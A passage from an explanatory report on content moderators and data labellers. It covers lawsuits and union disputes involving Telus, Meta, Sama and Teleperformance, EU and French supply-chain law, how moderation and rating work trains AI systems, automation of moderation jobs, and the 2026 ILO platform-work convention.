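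No ruling in the fifteen cases appears to have become public by December 2026. If the workers win, they will receive compensation based on their length of service. Since their pay was close to the Turkish minimum wage, this compensation may cost Telus less than a collective agreement would. Telus raised pay by an average of 44 per cent in January 2025, slightly more than inflation of 39 per cent. The organising drive may have contributed to the raise, but Telus did not say so.

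Çağrı-İş organised the workers in Türkiye. UNI has publicised the dispute and appealed to Telus and to clients such as TikTok, while the United Steelworkers and Canadian labour groups have pressed Telus in Canada, its home country. Telus has neither recognised Çağrı-İş nor announced that it will reinstate the dismissed workers.

### The loss of the Barcelona contract

CCC Barcelona Digital Services, a Telus subsidiary, had moderated content for Meta since 2018. After Meta ended the contract in 2025, the subsidiary dismissed 2,062 workers with compensation that the majority unions had negotiated, according to the AFP report *Juicio en España por el despido de 2.000 moderadores de contenido* (Ensegundos.do, 2026). The unions could bargain over compensation, but Meta had already made the decision that ended the jobs.

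In Spain, a minority union, FIST, went to court to have the dismissals of content moderators cancelled and the workers rehired. It argues that the companies were retaliating. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (AFP, The Straits Times, 2026) reports that more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with their working language, and that some had also sued over psychological harm. FIST rejects the economic explanation for the dismissals, partly because Telus still provides services elsewhere in Europe.

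At the hearing on 15 September 2026, the companies' lawyers replied that the subsidiary had acted for economic reasons after losing the contract. Meta's lawyer called the relationship "purely commercial" and denied FIST's claim that the companies formed a single network. If the companies are separate, losing its client gives the subsidiary an obvious reason to cut jobs, so FIST would probably have to show either that the companies acted together or that Meta ended the contract because of the lawsuits.

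Meta's statement that it moved the work elsewhere supports FIST's argument that the work did not disappear. But a company seeking only lower costs would also move the work, so the move does not prove retaliation. The court gave no date for its decision, and no ruling appears to have become public by December 2026. FIST brought the case with no announced role for UNI or the alliance. If FIST won, clients would have more reason to hesitate before leaving a site where workers had complained.

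### The lawsuits in Kenya and Ghana

Moderators in Kenya have gone to court to challenge Meta's claim that it is not their employer. Motaung sued in 2022, and about 185 other former moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel in 2023. According to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, the larger group says that Sama dismissed them for trying to organise a union and that Majorel, which had taken over the work, then blacklisted them from the same jobs. Both cases began before the alliance existed, with support from Foxglove.

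In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). The ruling contradicted the client's usual defence that it is not the employer, but it did not decide the whole case. Mediation began that August and collapsed in October. DW's *Kenya* reported that in December a judge found Meta was not in contempt of court over unpaid wages, and said the case would have priority if the parties could not settle.

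In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that it could not be sued in Kenya and let the moderators' case go ahead, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. They are seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

The labour court was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In late April, it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The ruling probably concerned a preliminary question rather than an award of damages. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had said the February postponement delayed progress towards a trial, and in November The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, was still calling for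 compensation, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

Around August 2026, another thirty former moderators sued Meta and Sama over trauma and exploitation, Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. They sought 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each.

A Kenyan court ruled in about June 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The case did not concern moderators, and the ruling may help them only a little because they work on the outsourcing firm's premises rather than Meta's. Parliament could also weaken workers' protections. In September 2025, Kenyan tech workers were opposing a bill that they said put foreign investment before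 workers' rights, Nderi (2025) reported in *Kenya*.

Context reported in 2025 that Meta already faced a workers' rights lawsuit in Ghana, but no ruling appears to have followed. The largest payment so far was in the United States, where Meta paid $52 million in 2020, five years before the alliance's launch, to settle claims by moderators with long-term mental health problems. Many of them had worked for outsourcing firms, which shows that a client can end up paying people it did not formally employ.

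### Supply-chain law in France and the EU

French law gives unions a way to hold an outsourcing firm's parent company responsible for conditions abroad. The 2017 duty of vigilance law requires large companies based in France to publish a plan to prevent serious harm to people, including at their foreign subsidiaries and established suppliers. The 2019 notice that UNI joined was based on this law. The law covers Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris, but not Telus, which is Canadian.

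On 9 September 2026, CGT-FAPT and two Kenyan groups, the Data Labelers Association and The Oversight Lab, gave Teleperformance three months, until about 9 December, to improve its plan. If it does not, they can take it to court in Paris. Mercy Mutemi, who heads The Oversight Lab, alleges that Teleperformance told Kenyan immigration officials that foreign recruits were coming for training rather than work. She says recruits without proper papers are afraid to complain because the company might use their status against them.

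Several of the groups' demands match the alliance's protocols, including living wages, less exposure to violent content and independent psychological care that continues after a contract ends. The groups also want Teleperformance to press its clients not to make commercial demands that damage workers' health. This would put indirect pressure on the clients, but a supplier that pressed too hard might lose the contract. CGT-FAPT does not list UNI, COWU or the alliance among the organisations behind the notice.

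EU law now puts less pressure on companies than labour experts consulted by Context in 2025 expected. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for and address human rights abuses in their supply chains. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in December 2025, it will apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. Companies from outside the EU will be covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. The amendments also delay compliance until July 2029 and remove the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so injured moderators would have to rely on national law to claim damages.

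Meta and Teleperformance are large enough to remain covered. Some smaller outsourcing firms may not be, although clients that are covered would still have duties concerning their suppliers. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, already applies but does little for working conditions. It requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each EU language and what training and support they receive, but it does not cap moderators' exposure to harmful content or their quotas.

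### Whether any company has adopted the protocols

By December 2026, no client or outsourcing firm had publicly signed the eight protocols or announced negotiations with the alliance itself. UNI and national unions negotiated the Teleperformance agreements, and other organisations or individual workers brought the main lawsuits.

Telus has made the strongest claim, saying that it already complies with all eight protocols. This is hard to reconcile with the eighth, on union recognition, since Telus went to court to stop Çağrı-İş from representing its moderators in Türkiye. Telus told Context that it "respects the rights of workers to organise". Even if Çağrı-İş was the wrong union under Turkish law, as Telus might argue, that would not explain why Telus has not offered to bargain voluntarily, as Teleperformance did in Ireland.

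An outsourcing firm would also struggle to adopt all the protocols alone, because it cannot abolish a quota that its client has written into the contract. A client could require every supplier to adopt the protocols at once, so that none lost business by complying. TikTok told TBIJ that its contracts with outsourcing firms already require support for moderators' wellbeing. TikTok could use the same contracts to limit exposure or remove quotas for the worst material, but has not announced a plan to do so.

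## Moderators, data labellers and the making of AI systems

A moderator's decision settles whether a post stays up, and a client can also use it as an example to train software to make similar decisions. Moderators may therefore be helping to build the systems that will take over part of their work. This also gives them interests in common with data labellers.

### How a moderation decision becomes training data

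Suppose a user uploads a video of a street fight. An automatic filter gives it a score of 0.6 for graphic violence, on a scale where 0 means almost certainly allowed and 1 almost certainly banned. The client has set the filter to remove anything above 0.95 and leave up anything below 0.2, so this video goes to a moderator, who watches it, picks "fighting with visible injury" from the client's list of categories and takes it down. The client's system stores the video with that category as its label.

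Later, engineers run the filter on many thousands of labelled videos and adjust it so that its scores better match the moderators' decisions. They hold back some of the videos to test it. If moderators removed 1,000 of the test videos and the filter catches 900, it misses one in ten. The improved filter might score the next video of a street fight at 0.97 and remove it before anyone sees it. Moderators still review videos with scores in the middle range, and their decisions become the next batch of labels.

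A filter also learns from moderators' mistakes. If people rushing to meet a quota keep marking news footage as gratuitous violence, the filter will tend to do the same. The labels have to be precise as well as correct, so some of UNI's interviewees had to stop using the blurring tools.

Meta says on its transparency website that its technology learns from reviewers' decisions. The moderators UNI Global Union interviewed believed they were training AI to moderate content, but UNI met nobody whose employer had explained what their labels were for. Their belief is plausible, though it doesn't prove that every client uses the labels this way. The alliance's third protocol would require detailed information about the job during recruitment, but none of the eight protocols explicitly requires a company to disclose how it uses the labels. Without that information, a union will find it hard to bargain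 over automation before jobs are cut.

### Labelling for chatbots

The best-known case of labelling for a chatbot took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI hired Sama to label passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. TIME reported in January 2023 that the Kenyan labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that could detect toxic text in ChatGPT's output and help remove it from training data. The work was very similar to content moderation, except that the labellers were not deciding whether to remove users' posts.

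Rating a chatbot's answers is a different task. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, each with a preferred answer. Engineers used these pairs to train a second model to score answers. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the model estimates the chance that a person prefers A as 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). That chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A scores one point higher. The engineers then trained the system to produce answers with high scores.

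Raters judge which answer is more helpful or accurate, whereas moderators mostly apply a client's rules. Much of the rating is harmless, but some workers have to check whether a chatbot will give instructions for violence or self-harm.

Other labelling jobs can be as disturbing as moderation. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data labelling company. He then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers as the human behind AI "sex bots". He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

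The alliance has good reasons to address OpenAI as well as TikTok and Meta. A firm that employed Facebook's moderators has also done work for OpenAI that exposed people to the same kinds of material. People who had worked on ChatGPT took part in the 2023 union vote in Nairobi, and Equidem later interviewed workers at firms serving OpenAI. The alliance's exposure limits would suit the toxic-text work well, but would do less for someone who rates cooking advice all day and whose main problems are low pay and irregular work.

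### The firms that supply data work

AI developers rarely disclose who labels their data. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, has traced some of the suppliers. In its March 2026 research, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count excludes OpenAI, and because it relies on public information, the true number for these five companies is probably higher.

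Some of the intermediaries are outsourcing firms, such as Telus Digital and Sama, which have both employed moderators. Others, such as Scale AI, Mercor and Clickworker, are crowdwork platforms, which hand out small tasks online to people who usually count as independent contractors. The distinction is not always clear. Silva groups Appen with the outsourcing firms, but Appen also relies on "independent contributors".

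A supplier may depend on one client for between 14 and 48 per cent of its revenue, while that client spreads its work over many suppliers. In 2023, American workers at Appen who were helping to train Google's AI model won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. The next year Google ended its contract with Appen, which had provided about 30 per cent of the company's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. This does not prove that Google was reacting to the raise, but moderators who organise also face the risk that their employer will lose its contract.

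Jobs can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the workers. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly did not want Meta to learn its plans, cut ties with Scale AI. A month later, Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. It told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

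The research network Fairwork has rated four of the 30 intermediaries, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Only one protected workers' freedom of association. Appen said it had since brought in pay rates at or above the local minimum wage, and Scale AI called Fairwork's method too subjective. Amazon referred SOMO to its standards for suppliers. However, in promotional material about how it screens labelling firms for its cloud marketplace, Amazon mentions security and non-disclosure agreements but not working conditions.

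### Whether AI is replacing moderators

UNI Global Union argues that AI cannot replace human judgement in moderation, because software struggles with context, sarcasm, cultural nuance and new kinds of harmful content. It also makes the stronger claim that AI "does not eliminate moderation jobs – it transforms them". But AI could eliminate moderation jobs even if it cannot replace human judgement.

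Suppose a platform receives 10 million videos a day and its filter sends 2 per cent of them, or 200,000, to people. If each moderator reviews 800 a day, the platform needs 250 moderators. If a better filter sends only 1 per cent, the platform needs 125, so half the jobs disappear even though people still decide every hard case. Some of those jobs could return if uploads increase or if the cases become harder and take longer to review.

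The job cuts at TikTok suggest that automation is one cause among several. In 2025, TikTok planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin. The union ver.di said that AI and outside contractors would take over their work, and the staff went on strike. In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of jobs at risk in the UK, mostly in London. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places, including other European offices and outside firms, and using AI more. The Communication Workers Union complained that the announcement came just before staff were due to vote on union recognition.

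The role of automation is less clear in Meta's cuts. The end of its contract with Sama in Nairobi could mean that software, another supplier or nobody took over the work. Meta said the work in Barcelona moved elsewhere.

EU law requires large platforms to report their number of moderators by language, which could help to show whether jobs have been moved or automated. If TikTok closes a team in Berlin and its number of German-language moderators stays the same, the jobs have probably moved. If the number falls while the amount of German content does not, automation is a better explanation, although the company may simply have decided to moderate less.

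Evidence on the quality of automated moderation is mixed. TikTok said in 2025 that automation identified and took down over 85 per cent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't measure how many removals were wrong or how much harmful content the software missed. Researchers at Zefr, a company that checks videos for advertisers, compared language models with human reviewers in 2025. On a measure that combines missed videos with false alarms, people scored 0.98 and the best model scored 0.91 at a small fraction of the cost. Newer models are probably better, but the task was simpler than applying a platform's full rules.

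When the pandemic kept reviewers at home in spring 2020, YouTube let its filters remove more videos without human review. Removals nearly doubled to 11.4 million in a quarter, while the number restored after appeals roughly quadrupled to about 160,000. The company brought back more human review later that year. Filters have improved a great deal since, so the episode is better evidence of the danger of removing people too early than of what software can do today. UNI's strong claim looks wrong for TikTok's moderators in Berlin and London, even if automation was only part of the reason TikTok cut their jobs.

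Fewer moderators would probably mean weaker unions, since the unions would lose members and dues and companies could more easily replace strikers. The threat of automation could also make workers cautious well before any software is ready. But the remaining moderators would handle the cases that filters cannot, and a strike by people with rare language skills could leave harmful videos online. The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone, which protects some human jobs, though not necessarily in Europe.

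The eight protocols offer moderators little help when software takes over their work. They demand permanent contracts, but not notice, retraining or severance pay. These protections may become more urgent for moderators than some of the alliance's existing demands.

### Workers without a common employer

The alliance can reach employees of outsourcing firms through its member unions, even when they work from home, as Teleperformance's staff in Ireland do.

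People who find tasks through a crowdwork platform are much harder to organise. They may never meet another worker, learn who the client is or have the legal status of an employee. Silva explains that they are paid per task, and only if the client approves the result. One platform that Google used required its workers to waive the right to collective legal action. In some countries, competition law also restricts bargaining by self-employed people.

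Many of these workers live where other jobs pay badly. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) set out to study data work across Latin America and found that most of the workers he met were in Venezuela. A Venezuelan who labels images for an American platform has no local branch of an outsourcing firm to bargain with. A national union could offer advice and campaign for better laws, but it could not follow the alliance's usual route of winning recognition and then negotiating a collective agreement.

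UNI tries to organise labellers as well as moderators through its wider campaign and the African project. Its African members want a binding, sector-wide agreement with technology companies, according to African Tech Workers Rising's *Organizing for justice in the digital supply chain*. Such an agreement could cover people with different employers, but the technology companies would have to sign it.

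### The ILO convention on platform work

A treaty adopted in June 2026 could help some of the workers whom unions find hardest to reach. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. Its annual conference approved the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to RIPESS (2026), a network of social economy organisations, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it. Eleven governments abstained, including those of Germany, the United Kingdom and India.

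The convention covers both employees and self-employed people whose work is organised or facilitated by a "digital labour platform". Such a platform uses automated decision-making to arrange work at a customer's request. Crowdwork platforms for data labelling easily fit this definition. Their workers would gain rights to organise and bargain, to receive a written explanation of important automated decisions, and to leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) gives exposure to harmful content online as an example of such a situation. The convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and requires governments only to consider it for the self-employed.

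It is less clear whether the convention covers moderators at ordinary outsourcing firms. Bulatlat's *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention* (2026) lists content moderators among the workers the convention covers, but this may only apply to those who get work through a labour platform. Hosting videos does not make TikTok a labour platform for everyone who moderates them.

One argument that the convention covers Telus moderators is that Telus is itself a labour platform, because it uses software to distribute work that a client has requested. But that broad a reading would also cover many ordinary offices that use automated scheduling. Bot Populi notes that conventional employers are adopting the same management tools and describes equal protection for their staff as a future goal for unions, which suggests that the convention does not already provide it. The other argument is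 that Telus is an "intermediary", a term that includes companies in a subcontracting chain. But the definition in the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires the chain to lead to a labour platform, so a firm that supplies staff to a crowdwork platform would qualify, but one that only moderates videos for TikTok probably would not.

The convention would not solve the problem of unexplained labels either. It requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work, but a filter that learns from their labels may not be one of them.

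The convention will bind only the countries that ratify it, and will come into force 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications. No country appeared to have ratified it by mid-September 2026, when Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* described ratification as a step still to come. BWI's *Mauritius* reported that unions in Mauritius met the labour minister on 7 September to ask for ratification. In the Philippines, one of the alliance's founding countries, a network of outsourcing workers called BIEN is also campaigning for it.

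### Other organisations of data workers

Data labellers can join Kenya's Data Labelers Association directly. Its president, Joan Kinyua, is a data labeller, and Asia is its secretary general. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Computer Weekly reported that 339 people had joined soon after its launch in early 2025. In February 2026, the association held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up more members and help them tell their stories.

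The association had outside help from the start. According to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers document their own conditions, the Kenyan organisation Siasa Place played a key role in founding the association. A works council in Essen, Germany, advised it on strategy. The association has since used French law against Teleperformance alongside a French union. This lets it put pressure on an outsourcing firm without being a recognised bargaining partner.

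In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, admits both Google employees and contractors. Members pay 1 per cent of their earnings in dues. The union mostly campaigns without formal recognition from Google, as it did for the Appen workers.

CWA and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. The union's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour for a median 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. Just over half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent thought it would replace their own. The survey may have the same selection bias as UNI's, and the workers' beliefs are not evidence of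 what the clients intend.

Data Workers United is a looser network. Its models include works councils at TikTok and two outsourcing firms in Germany, the Kenyan association, and strikes by moderators in Spain, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. At the launch event, a Venezuelan worker advised people with no colleagues nearby, a group the alliance has trouble reaching, to start by talking to others and collecting information.

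| Organisation | Who takes part | Money and support | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators | Moderators, through national unions | UNI; a German foundation supported the founding meeting | Shared demands, campaigns, help with bargaining |
| Data Labelers Association | Individual labellers in Kenya | Early help from Siasa Place and a German works council | Mutual support, public testimony, legal pressure |
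| AWU-CWA | Alphabet employees and contractors | Members' dues; part of a national union | Workplace campaigns, research |
| Data Workers United | Data workers, researchers and activists | The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, a philanthropic body | Networking, training, support for labour disputes |

Dues make a union less dependent on donors, but they raise little from badly paid workers. If dues were 1 per cent of income, an American on the median income in the AWU-CWA survey would pay about $226 a year. A labeller who earned $3 a day for 250 days would pay $7.50, so an organisation with 1,000 such members would collect $7,500. Groups of low-paid data workers will therefore probably need money from richer unions or foundations for a long time. A foundation can pay for meetings and training even where no employer recognises a union, but it can also change its priorities and stop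 funding them.
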